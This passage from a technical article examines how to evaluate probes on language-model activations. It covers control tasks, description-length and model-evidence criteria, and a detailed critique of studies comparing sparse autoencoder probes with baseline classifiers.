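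Which layer is more selective also depends on the probe. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. Layer 2 was more selective with a neural probe (1.4 against −1.0), but layer 1 was slightly more selective with a simpler one (6.7 against 6.2). The text of the paper nevertheless describes layer 2 as more selective with every probe.

Pimentel and colleagues object that memorisation is a normal part of knowing a language, so it makes little sense to penalise a probe for it. They also point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns a word's tag from the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. Selectivity therefore penalises probes for being able to do something quite trivial.

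Control accuracy also depends on the representation, not just the probe. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy on the real task gives the same linear probe a control accuracy of 75.7% with the untrained network, 71.2% with layer 1 and 65.2% with layer 2. Layer 2 has higher selectivity only because words are harder to recognise from it, since its accuracy on the real task is lower. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that random labels can only show what the probe has learned. It tests a probe that prompts the language model. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite.

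Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defended control tasks in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* by comparing them with the alternative that Pimentel and colleagues had proposed, which removes information from the representation instead of randomising the labels. They found the two equivalent, in theory and in experiments, as long as the control is random. Controls can also make different methods agree more closely. *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ranked attention heads, the components that move information between words, in BERT and a related model by how well they matched grammatical relations. Lowering the rank of heads that also did well on ungrammatical or mislabelled examples raised the rank correlation between methods by at least 0.1. The study did not train classifiers on activations, so it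 is only indirect evidence about probes.

A word-level control is useless for many current tasks. In the basketball task, each prompt is a different name. If no name occurs in both the training and test data, a probe can't use the random labels of the training names to predict those of the test names. Every probe then has an expected AUC of 0.5 on the control, so selectivity would be the ordinary AUC minus a constant.

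### Count the bits needed to describe the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how well a probe performs and how much effort it takes to reach that performance. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations but only Alice has the labels, and count the bits Alice needs to send the labels to Bob. A better probe makes the labels more predictable, so she needs fewer bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the count must also include the bits he needs to obtain it.

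The online code handles this by having both of them train the same probe as the labels arrive. With K possible labels, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any probe, at log₂K bits each. Both then train on those labels, and she uses the resulting probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the data run out:

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p_i(next block of labels | representations)

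where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 100 yes/no labels. The first ten take 10 bits to encode. A probe trained on those ten gives a probability of 0.7 to the correct label for each of the next ten, which take 10 × 0.515, or about 5.1 bits. A probe trained on 20 labels gives 0.8 to the correct label for each of the next 30, which take 9.7 bits. A probe trained on 50 gives 0.9 for each of the last 50, which take 7.6 bits. The total is about 32 bits, compared with 100 bits without a probe. If two representations reach the same final accuracy, the one from which the probe learns faster has the shorter code.

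The variational code charges for the probe directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(y|x)]

Here α is the prior distribution over the probe's weights θ that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution over θ after training. The first term is the code length for the weights, which grows as β moves away from α. The second is the code length for the labels, averaged over weights drawn from β.

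Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a larger neural probe. Layer 0 contains the vectors of single words, before the network has combined them with the rest of the sentence. Codelengths are for the variational code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control | Codelength, real task | Codelength, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
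| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A word's own vector is enough to look up its random tag, but not to tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but their codelength was longer in all ten. Codelength also varied less between seeds. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%), but the codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart across all five seeds.

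Layer 1 represents parts of speech better than layer 2 by codelength, but worse by selectivity. The rankings differ because selectivity subtracts a control, not because codelength counts bits instead of correct answers. If we compute a kind of selectivity from codelengths, as how much longer the control code is than the part-of-speech code, we get 385 for layer 1 and 509 for layer 2, so layer 2 is ahead again.

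Voita and Titov report that their two codes agree, and they mostly do. On two of seven further tasks, recognising named entities and classifying relations between words, the codes rank ELMo's layers differently, but the gaps are small.

Codelength also depends on the number of labels. Suppose learning the task from A takes 50 bits and each label then takes 0.50 bits, while B takes 200 bits to learn from and then 0.45 bits per label. A has the shorter code for 1,000 labels (550 bits against 650), and B has the shorter code for 10,000 (4,700 against 5,050). The two codes are equally long at 3,000 labels.

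Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic problem in *Pareto Probing*. The number of bits needed to encode a probe's weights depends on the prior, so someone can always choose a prior that makes their preferred probe look simple. The online code avoids a prior over weights but still requires a choice of probe, training procedure and block sizes. Voita and Titov's results over ten settings suggest that such choices affect codelength less than accuracy, but don't rule out a reversal in other settings.

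### Report the whole trade-off

*Pareto Probing* recommends plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes instead of reducing both to one number. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto optimal probes form a frontier. For A and B, the frontier would include the linear probe on A and the neural probe on B. Neither representation would dominate the other, which is consistent with the table.

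The paper also shows the problem with choosing a probe only for its simplicity. The simplest probes did best on one-hot vectors, which encode only the identity of the word. When complexity was measured by the size of a linear probe's weight matrix, one-hot and fastText vectors gave better part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. A dictionary of the tags seen in training labelled 86% of English words correctly, so there was little room for BERT to do better.

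On a harder task, reconstructing the grammatical tree of a sentence, BERT had a larger area under the frontier than fastText in four of five languages. In English, BERT scored 0.57 and fastText 0.40. In Marathi, fastText was slightly ahead, at 0.27 to 0.25. The choice of task can therefore matter as much as the choice of probe. There is also no agreed measure of probe complexity. The paper uses several, including how well a probe can memorise shuffled labels, and warns that the choice affects the findings.

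### Choose the probe by model evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, give each representation its own probe and choose it by Bayesian model evidence. For a representation R and a type of probe P, the evidence is the probability of the observed labels, averaged over all the weights θ that P allows before training:

evidence(R, P) = ∫ p(labels | θ, R) p(θ | P) dθ

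A representation's score is the highest model evidence that any probe in the candidate set achieves on it. The candidate probes vary in their number of layers and in the strength of the penalty on large weights, which acts as a prior.

The averaging penalises unnecessary flexibility. Suppose ten examples have yes/no labels, and a simple probe can express only four labellings of them, each equally likely in advance. If one of the four is correct, the simple probe's evidence is 1/4. A flexible probe that can express all 1,024 labellings, again equally likely, has evidence of only 1/1,024. If none of the four is correct, the simple probe's evidence is zero and the flexible probe has the higher evidence. Immer and colleagues note that evidence and description length are equivalent for probabilistic models. Here, evidence of 1/4 and 1/1,024 corresponds to codelengths of 2 and 10 bits.

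They tested this on 28 tasks, with linear probes and neural probes of one or two hidden layers. Random vectors never beat trained representations. For most tasks about single words or pairs of words, a neural probe had the highest evidence, except on random vectors, where a linear probe that always predicts the most common label was enough. FastText had higher evidence than BERT for verb tense and on every Turkish task about single words, while BERT had higher evidence for grammatical relations in all six languages. On two tasks about whole passages, a linear probe had the highest evidence for every representation, but that evidence was barely higher than for random vectors, so those probes may have been ignoring their input.

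Immer and colleagues argue that two representations need not be evaluated with the same probe. Using a linear probe for both measures how well each representation suits linear probes. The comparison is fairer if each gets the most suitable probe from the same broad set. In their view, selectivity and description length were designed to compare probes rather than representations.

They also criticise *Pareto Probing* for depending on a measure of complexity, and present the evidence as not needing one. But the prior in the integral plays the same role, so the earlier objection about priors still applies. They use the data to choose the prior, by maximising the evidence over many architectures and penalties. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the choice of which architectures to include is still arbitrary. The maximisation is also a form of model selection, so it can overfit.

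### How much do rankings change in practice?

Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much the choice of classifier and training-set size changes a ranking of sentence encoders, which turn sentences into vectors. They tested seven encoders on nine English tasks, such as detecting whether two words have swapped places, using four kinds of classifier and six training-set sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 examples. For each task, they correlated the seven encoders' scores under one set-up with their scores under another. A correlation near 1 means that the encoders' relative scores are much the same under both set-ups.

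| Classifiers compared | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and neural network | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Neural network and random forest | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | 0.20 | −0.06 |

When only the training-set size changed, the average correlation across all pairs of sizes was between 0.80 and 0.86 for three of the classifiers and 0.67 for naive Bayes. Naive Bayes treats every number in the vector as independent evidence.

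Some of this disagreement may be noise. A correlation over seven encoders is imprecise, and Eger and colleagues counted any correlation with a p-value above 0.2 as zero, which lowers the averages when the true correlations are positive. The low figures for naive Bayes are less worrying than they look, because they did not tune it and it assumes that features are independent, which is a poor fit for most representations. The agreement between logistic regression and neural networks is more relevant to current practice, and with an average correlation of 0.79, the ranking of encoders can still differ between the two.

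They found that logistic regression with 10,000 training examples agreed best with the other set-ups. The smallest and largest training sets agreed least with the other sizes, although 100,000 was the default in the toolkit they used. They warn against mistaking this "region of stability" for a "region of truth", since most classifiers may produce the same ranking simply because they share a weakness.

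There is less evidence from newer language models. In Wu and Wei's study, linear and neural probes performed almost equally well, which suggests that a reversal like the one between A and B is unlikely on a simple true/false task with plentiful labels. Researchers still use description length, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes implementation details for a description-length probe.

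### Matching the rule to the claim

The best-performing probe is the right choice for showing that a property is readable. One success on fresh test data is enough, and a weaker probe's failure doesn't count against it. The researcher still needs a baseline that lacks the learned information. If the same words appear in both training and test data, a control task can show how much a probe could achieve by memorisation alone. The researcher can also split the data by word, as Immer and colleagues did for their single-word tasks, so that memorising words doesn't help.

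The claim that one representation makes a property easier to read is harder to support, because ease depends on the kind of probe and the amount of data. If the claim is about linear readability, both representations should get the same linear probe, tuned in the same way. If it is about learning from few labels, online codelength or a plot of AUC against training-set size is a better measure. Model evidence suits comparisons where each representation may have a different probe and extra flexibility should be penalised. Selectivity is less suitable as the main score, because it can be higher for one representation just because words are harder to recognise from it. When reasonable probes give different rankings, the researcher should report all of them.

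Choosing the best probe separately for each task can confound the representation with the probe. Suppose one paper reports 0.86 for representation A with a linear probe, and another reports 0.90 for representation B with a neural probe. If we first give A the neural probe, the score rises by 0.02, and switching to B adds another 0.02. If we switch to B first, the score falls by 0.04, and the neural probe then adds 0.08. Both calculations are correct, so we can't attribute a single share of the 0.04 gap to the representation.

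Giving both representations the same candidate probes removes the unfair advantage, but the result still depends on which probes are included. A wins when all the candidates are linear, but adding a neural probe makes B win. A claim based on the best probe per task should therefore name the candidates and include both representations' scores with each probe.

When the claim is that a new method is useful, the right rule is to choose the best pair of representation and probe for each task. Confounding the two does no harm here, because someone who builds a detector will deploy them together and doesn't need to know which is responsible for its performance. A simpler probe is then preferable only if it reduces the cost or the number of labels needed, or makes the detector more reliable on new data.

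## Does adding a new kind of probe help when the best one is picked per task?

The same researchers reported a promising result for sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes and then, within months, a negative one. Between the two results, they changed how they chose which probes to compare, but they also added tasks and altered the SAE probes, so the change in selection doesn't account for the whole reversal.

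### The two-week study

Kantamneni and Engels first tested SAE probes in a two-week research sprint, which they wrote up online. They collected more than 60 yes/no datasets and used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on between 2 and 1,024 examples, tuned them without looking at the test data, and computed each probe's AUC on 300 test examples.

An SAE probe beat the best baseline in 27% of comparisons across datasets and training sizes, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. Baselines won most of the remaining comparisons, and there were many ties. The sprint also produced encouraging results with mislabelled training data, and the two researchers concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

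However, they had used the test data for two choices, which push the win rate in opposite directions.

They chose the best of the five baseline methods by its test AUC, separately for each comparison. They rightly called this cheating in the baselines' favour, since the highest of five noisy scores is too high on average. If half the test examples were positive, an AUC of 0.85 would have a standard error of 0.022. With five equally good baselines and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the best score would be too high by 0.012. An SAE probe as good as the baselines would then lose most of the time. The baselines' real advantage was probably smaller, since logistic regression was usually the best of them, so the other four had less chance of winning by luck.

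They also used test data to choose the SAE. Of those available, they kept the one that beat the baselines most often, which had a million latents, about 193 of them active at once. This raises the SAE probes' win rate, because they maximised the figure they reported. But they chose the SAE only once, using a win rate over 60 datasets and many training sizes, so most of the luck averages out. Luck has a larger effect on the baseline's results because they chose the baseline afresh every time. On balance, the two choices probably made SAE probes look worse.

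The more serious problem is that a win rate doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted which tasks the SAE probe would win. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh report that SAE probes won on some very noisy datasets when they picked the probe with the higher test AUC. When they chose by validation AUC instead, they could not reliably identify the better probe, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

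Taking the higher test AUC on each task can never show a loss, because the baseline's score is used wherever the SAE probe is worse. If two probes were equally good, with the same standard error and correlation as above, this method would still show an average gain of about 0.006.

The higher win rate with few examples is also weaker evidence than it looks, because more variable results can raise the win rate without improving the average. Subhash and Josh found that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses at small training sizes. Suppose SAE probes are 0.02 worse on average at every size, and the difference is normally distributed across comparisons. They would win 27% of comparisons with a standard deviation of 0.033, and 35% with a standard deviation of 0.052.

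### The comparison on 113 tasks

For the full paper, Kantamneni and colleagues nearly doubled the number of datasets and stopped using test data to choose between methods. They deliberately included hard tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. Prompts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens.

The model and layer are the same as in the sprint, and the baselines are the 50 candidates described earlier. For logistic regression, principal component analysis and nearest neighbours, the ten settings each are spaced over a fixed range. XGBoost and the small neural network have too many hyperparameters for that, so Kantamneni and colleagues draw ten combinations at random for each.

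SAE probes use only logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. The team used three SAEs, with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, and trained one probe on the top 16 latents of each and another on the top 128. Trying ten penalty strengths for each of these six probes adds 60 candidates to the 50 baselines.

The validation AUC that picks each method's settings, computed by the rules given earlier for each training size, then picks the method as well.

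Three sets of conditions use this procedure:

| Conditions | What varies | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing: up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | standard |
| Data scarcity | 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 | standard |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positives from 5% to 95% | same share of positives as in training |

In two further conditions, mislabelled training data and a shift in the kind of prompt, the validation data no longer resemble the test data. In these conditions, the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

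### What the marginal gain measures

Kantamneni and colleagues call their test a quiver of arrows, with each probing method as an arrow. Let B be the set of baseline probes for a task and S the set of SAE probes. For any set of probes C, let w(C) be the one with the highest validation AUC, and let T be a probe's test AUC. Then

marginal gain = T(w(B ∪ S)) − T(w(B))

The first term is the test AUC of the probe chosen from the new kind and the baselines together, and the second is the test AUC of the probe chosen from the baselines alone. Both choices are made on validation data.

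Here are four invented tasks, with the best baseline and the best SAE probe by validation AUC:

| Task | Baseline: validation | Baseline: test | SAE: validation | SAE: test | Chosen | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | baseline | 0 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 | SAE | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 | SAE | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.90 | baseline | 0 |

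The mean marginal gain is −0.0025, but other summaries of the same results give quite different impressions. The SAE probe has the higher test AUC on half the tasks, and picking the probe with the higher test AUC on each task gives a gain of 0.01. On average, the SAE probe's test AUC is 0.0125 lower than the other probe's, mostly because of task 4, which doesn't affect the marginal gain.

If the SAE probe doesn't win on validation data, both people end up with the same baseline and the gain is exactly zero. This means that

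mean marginal gain = (share of tasks where an SAE probe is chosen) × (mean gain on those tasks)

In the example, this is 1/2 × −0.005. When the share is small, the mean will be close to zero almost regardless of the results on the chosen tasks. If selection on validation data yields an SAE probe for 14 of 113 tasks, a mean gain of 0.01 would require an average improvement of 0.08 on those 14, and no task with a baseline score above 0.92 can improve that much. It therefore helps to report the share and the gain on the chosen tasks as well as their product.

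We can also work out what to expect from a single new probe. Suppose its true AUC exceeds the baseline's by d, and the difference between their validation scores has normal noise with standard deviation σ. The new probe is chosen with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so

expected marginal gain = d × Φ(d/σ)

With 100 positive and 100 negative validation examples, AUCs near 0.85 and a correlation of 0.8, σ is about 0.017:

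| True advantage of the new probe | Probability that it is chosen | Expected marginal gain |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 99.8% | +0.0499 |
| +0.02 | 87% | +0.0175 |
| +0.01 | 72% | +0.0072 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| −0.01 | 28% | −0.0028 |
| −0.02 | 13% | −0.0025 |
| −0.05 | 0.2% | −0.0001 |

Adding a much worse probe barely lowers the average, because it is almost never chosen. A probe slightly worse than the baseline does the most harm, but even that lowers the average by at most 0.003 here. A mean gain near zero could therefore mean that the new method is as good as the baselines or that it is far worse. Practitioners have no reason to add it in either case, but the two cases support very different claims about the representation.

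Choosing the best probe per task also favours a method that is good at some tasks and bad at others. If the new probe is better by 0.02 on half the tasks and worse by 0.02 on the rest, the average difference in a direct comparison is zero, but the mean marginal gain is 0.0075. SAE probes would therefore benefit if they were clearly better on a sizeable group of tasks, even if they were worse on most of the others.

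The table has only one probe on each side. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that adding a batch of SAE probes may put them at a disadvantage, since each one could do well on validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data. Sunaryono found that more candidates led to more false improvements, which supports this worry.

But the baselines get many chances too. If all the candidates on each side were equally good, with a correlation of 0.8, luck would raise the best score among 60 SAE candidates by less than 0.001 more than it would raise the best among 50 baselines. The disadvantage would be larger if the SAE candidates differed more from one another than the baselines do. Kantamneni and colleagues defend the procedure anyway, because a practitioner who adds SAE probes also takes on this risk.

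### Results

In standard conditions, selection on validation data chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Adding them changed nothing on the other 99 tasks, so the average loss on those 14 was about eight times the overall average loss. A few bad choices could have caused this, so it doesn't show that SAE probes reliably do harm when chosen. Still, the result would be hard to explain if SAE probes were clearly better on a large group of tasks and validation data could identify those tasks.

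Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to help little in standard conditions, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations, and 1,024 balanced examples are enough for an ordinary probe to find the right direction. They hoped that a short list of meaningful latents would help when examples were few or one class was rare.

Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any of the 20 training sizes or 19 class ratios. SAE probes were chosen on validation data more often in these conditions, on up to 40 tasks, but they were no better on average than the baselines they replaced.

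Class imbalance makes the choice of probe less reliable. SAE probes were chosen more often at extreme class ratios, where the validation set has few examples of one class. If only 5% of 205 validation examples are positive, or about ten, the standard error of an AUC of 0.85 is 0.077, compared with 0.0275 when the classes are balanced. With this much noise, a probe can be chosen for many more tasks without being any better.

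The results were similar on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The team used layer 16, where the baselines did slightly better than at other layers, and one SAE with 128,000 latents. SAE probes gave no improvement when data was scarce or imbalanced. In standard conditions they were not significantly better than the baselines either, though they did well on a few tasks, which had not happened with Gemma.

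A quiver keeps only one probe per task. The paper's abstract calls the combined sets ensembles, which often means that the predictions of several classifiers are averaged. Averaging the predictions of an SAE probe and a baseline can work better than using either alone if they make different mistakes, but choosing one of them doesn't test this.

### Ties when there are few examples

With very few examples, most methods have a perfect validation AUC. With three or fewer training examples, the validation score is the AUC on the training data, which is easy to make perfect. With slightly more, leave-two-out cross-validation holds out two examples at a time. The AUC of a held-out positive and negative is 1 if the probe ranks them correctly and 0 otherwise, so a probe that ranks every such pair correctly also has a perfect score.

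Kantamneni and colleagues break ties in favour of SAE probes. If several SAE probes tie, they choose the one from the SAE with the fewest latents, and then the one that uses the most latents as inputs. This is why SAE probes are chosen so often at small training sizes, so their frequent selection there is little evidence that they work well.

The rule also makes the marginal gain depend on tied tasks, where the validation data give no reason to prefer either probe. On these tasks, the gain is the SAE probe's test AUC minus the baseline's, but it would be zero if ties went to the baseline. If 40 of the 113 tasks were tied and the SAE probe's test AUC were 0.02 lower on each, breaking ties in its favour would lower the mean gain by 0.007.

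Someone deciding whether to add SAE probes to an existing set of methods would more naturally keep the baseline in a tie. But the rule Kantamneni and colleagues used makes their result with few examples more informative. It selects SAE probes on many tasks where the validation data can't rule them out, so the marginal gain is closer to a direct comparison between SAE probes and the baseline. If SAE probes had been much better with so few examples, the average gain would have been positive.

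A researcher could avoid many ties by choosing probes by a finer score, such as the probability they give to the correct labels. Two probes that both rank every example correctly can still give those labels different probabilities.

### The direct comparison

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared probes without choosing one per task, to check whether SAE probes failed only because they were selected on the wrong tasks using validation data. They took the SAE probe and the baseline that each performed best of their kind in standard conditions and compared their test AUCs in all the conditions. The baseline, logistic regression, had the higher average every time.

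They also list individual results for some of the tasks. In this table, the SAE probe uses 128 latents from an SAE with an L0 of 408, and both probes read only the last token:

| What the probe has to predict | Logistic regression on activations | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| whether a text contains the phrase "living room" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| whether an athlete plays basketball | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| whether a commonsense statement is true | 0.695 | 0.708 |
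| whether a post is hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 |
| whether one sentence leaves the truth of another open | 0.856 | 0.807 |
| whether two sentences mean the same | 0.891 | 0.823 |

Of the 46 tasks in the full list, the SAE probe is ahead on only one, the commonsense statements. It is level to three decimal places on nine and behind on the other 36. On average, it is behind by 0.015. The median deficit is 0.008, so a few tasks with large gaps account for much of the average.

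A deficit of 0.015 is compatible with a marginal gain close to zero. Where the SAE probe is much worse, as on the sentence pairs, selection on validation data will usually pick the other probe, so the gap won't lower the quiver's score. Where both probes score nearly 1, the choice hardly matters. The quiver comparison is therefore not evidence that SAE latents are as good a basis for probes as the activations.

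### Where test data still influenced the design

Kantamneni and colleagues did not keep the test data entirely separate from model selection. To narrow down the available SAEs, they trained probes on all of them with 1,024 examples and compared the average test AUCs. The number of latents in the SAE (its width) hardly mattered, but a higher L0 helped, as did using more latents as inputs. They therefore kept the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths, and used the same comparison to choose how many latents to use as inputs.

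They acknowledge this as a slight leak. It favours SAE probes by giving them settings known to do well on the test data, so it can't explain why those probes failed to help. It is also likely to be small, because the choice was based on 113 tasks rather than one. The standard error is about 0.009 for one test set of average size, but less than 0.001 for the average over 113 tasks with separate test sets. If 50 equally good SAEs had errors with a correlation of 0.8, the best-scoring one would gain less than 0.001 from luck.

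Kantamneni and colleagues argue that the leak resembles general advice that a later practitioner could take from the paper, such as to prefer a higher L0. This is reasonable if the advice carries over to new tasks, but results on these 113 tasks can't confirm that, because the team found the pattern on those same tasks.

The choice of layer worked in the opposite direction, since the SAE probes had to use the layer that suited the baselines best.

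### Was it fair to use one layer?

In the comments on the post by Subhash and Josh, one reader objected to the choice of layer 20. The reader argued that the model might represent a concept with a few simple features at another layer but not at layer 20. A probe on 16 or 128 latents would then have little to work with, while a baseline could still do fairly well by combining thousands of weak signals or by using a nonlinear method. The reader proposed adding several layers to the quiver for every method.

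One reply to this comment was that a fixed layer does somewhat favour the baselines, but probably didn't make much difference. Neither side offered an experiment. The replication on Llama doesn't settle the question, since it also used one layer for all tasks.

The proposed test would be the right way to decide whether SAE probes are useful, because a practitioner can choose a layer for each task. But it would also make the choice noisier. Five layers would give 250 baseline candidates and 300 SAE candidates, so on each side there would be more chances to pick a probe that scored well by luck. If only a few tasks benefited from another layer, bad choices on the other tasks could cancel out some of the gain. Restricting the test to two or three well-separated layers would limit this noise.

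The same reader gave two more reasons why even an ideal SAE, which had found every feature at a layer without error, could lose:

- The model may not represent the property as a simple feature at any layer. The reader doubted, for example, that Gemma keeps track of whether one half of a prompt follows from the other unless someone asks it to.
- The property may be a combination of many features, more than the probe is allowed to use.

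The results give some support to both. Subhash and Josh found in their first study that SAE probes tended to compare better with baselines on tasks that a single latent could do alone. In the table above, the SAE probe matches logistic regression at detecting the phrase "living room", for which one latent has a test AUC of 0.999, but falls well behind on tasks about the relation between two sentences. We would see much the same pattern, though, if current SAEs had missed the features that matter for comparing sentences, so we can't infer from it how an ideal SAE would do.

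These last two reasons don't make the comparison unfair to SAE probes as detectors, because a probe that can't read as many latents as a property needs will work badly in practice too. But they do limit what the negative result implies about other uses of SAEs. The reader argued that people mostly want SAEs to discover how a model works when they don't know what to look for, and that only those planning to use them for probing should change their minds much. The reply agreed that the results matter little to someone who only wants to discover unknown features, but still counted them as bad news because its author had hoped SAEs would be useful more broadly.

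### Later tests and attempts to improve SAE probes

To check whether the SAEs in the main comparison were poor ones, Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs gave slightly better probes in standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread in the results. For each design, the team took the highest average test AUC over several values of L0. This makes every design look a little better than it is, and a design with more L0 values to choose from would benefit most.

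Kantamneni and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Gallifant and others in which SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-related datasets. The SAE probes used every latent instead of a selected few, combined information from many tokens, and converted each latent to a yes/no value. The baselines used only a single token, so the advantage may have come from the extra tokens rather than the SAE. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the yes/no conversion on their own multi-token probes, the probes performed worse.

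Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* that SAEs have strong potential to improve interpretability, generalisation and control. This view is more favourable than the one Kantamneni and colleagues reached with language models, but the two are compatible, because a feature can generalise well in a vision model without adding anything to a set of well-tuned text probes.

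Malandri, Mercorio and Serino, in *ProbeSAE*, which accompanies a paper accepted for a 2026 conference, start from the gap between ordinary linear probes and probes on SAE latents, and try to close it by changing the SAE. They take one that someone has already trained and continue training it to minimise

reconstruction error + λ × (number of non-zero latents) + β × (classification error)

The first two terms are standard for an SAE. The third is the error of a probe that reads the latents, so training pushes the SAE to make the labelled property easy to read. Malandri and colleagues state that this directly reduces the gap.

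If adding a ProbeSAE helps, that finding is about a different method from an ordinary SAE. Ordinary SAEs learn without labels, and researchers originally hoped that their latents would already match the properties people care about. A ProbeSAE learns from the task's labels, which makes it partly a probe itself. To test whether it is useful, a researcher would have to keep the validation and test labels out of both this extra training and the training of the final probe. It would also be fair to give the baselines comparable tuning, which Kantamneni and colleagues regard as a main lesson of their own study.

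The 113 tasks are available as a software package, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, which runs on any SAE compatible with a common library, in standard, data-scarce or class-imbalanced conditions. Its main use is to score SAEs by how well probes on their latents perform. This can show that one SAE is better than another even if both are worse than logistic regression on the activations. The package can also train the baselines. Repeating the quiver comparison for a new SAE requires running both the baselines and the SAE probes and choosing between them on validation data.

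## What happens when validation data do not resemble the test data?

Choosing a probe by its validation AUC only helps if probes that score well on the validation data also do well on the data they later classify. Up to this point, both kinds of data have mostly come from the same source, so noise was the main cause of bad choices. More validation examples reduce noise, but they can't correct for distribution shift, a systematic difference between the two kinds of data.

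### What a validation score is worth

Suppose that validation scores V and test performance T follow a bivariate normal distribution across candidates, with correlation r. (This is not the earlier r, which was the correlation between two candidates' errors.) The expected test performance of a candidate with validation score V is then

E[T | V] = μ_T + r × s_T × (V − μ_V) / s_V

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation across candidates. The highest of m independent validation scores is on average c_m standard deviations above the mean, with the same c_m as before, so

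expected test advantage of the winner over an average candidate = r × c_m × s_T

If the candidates' test AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.02, this gives:

| r | Advantage, 5 candidates | Advantage, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.007 | −0.013 |

At r = 0, selecting a probe by its validation score is no better on average than picking one at random. If r is negative, adding candidates lowers the expected test performance of the selected probe.

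Noise and shift both lower r. Let ρ be the correlation between a candidate's true AUC on the validation source and its true AUC on the test source. With 100 positive and 100 negative validation examples, and the same noise assumptions as before, r is about 0.85 × ρ. Unlimited validation examples would raise r only to ρ. For five candidates, this would increase the advantage from 0.020 to 0.023 if ρ is 1, but only from 0.006 to 0.007 if ρ is 0.3.

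By the formula, if a researcher already knows that logistic regression is better than the average candidate by 0.01, always using it beats choosing among five candidates for each task whenever r is below 0.43.

### Flipped labels

Kantamneni and colleagues did not choose a separate probe for each task in two of their conditions. In one, they flipped randomly chosen training labels, at 11 rates from 0 to 50%. The validation examples came from the training data, so some of their labels were flipped too, while the test labels stayed correct. They argued that a practitioner would rather use whichever method had worked best elsewhere than trust corrupted validation scores. They therefore compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe, which used 128 latents from the SAE with about 16,000 latents.

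Random flips do less damage to validation scores than this argument implies. If the classes are balanced and each label has probability f of being wrong, a probe with a true AUC of A has an expected AUC on the corrupted labels of

0.5 + (1 − 2f) × (A − 0.5)

Every probe's AUC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the gaps between candidates shrink but their expected order doesn't change. With 30% of labels flipped, true AUCs of 0.85 and 0.83 become 0.640 and 0.632, and making up for the smaller gap would take about six times as many validation examples. At 50%, the labels contain no information and r is zero. Choosing a probe for each task could therefore still work with mild label noise and plenty of validation data, but the team had only about 205 validation examples per task.

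In the original two-week study, Subhash and Josh found that SAE probes beat logistic regression on more than 40% of datasets when 30% of the labels were flipped. When more labels were flipped, SAE probes did better on more than 60% of datasets, and by larger margins. The gains were clearest on tasks that involve detecting whether a text contains a particular phrase. Subhash and Josh attributed the gains to the probes' small number of meaningful inputs, which makes them less able to fit wrong labels.

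The full paper reversed this result. Logistic regression had the higher average AUC, and the SAE probe performed worse as the noise increased, although it still beat logistic regression in many individual cases. SAE probes didn't improve on the baselines with noisy labels on Llama-3.1-8B either.

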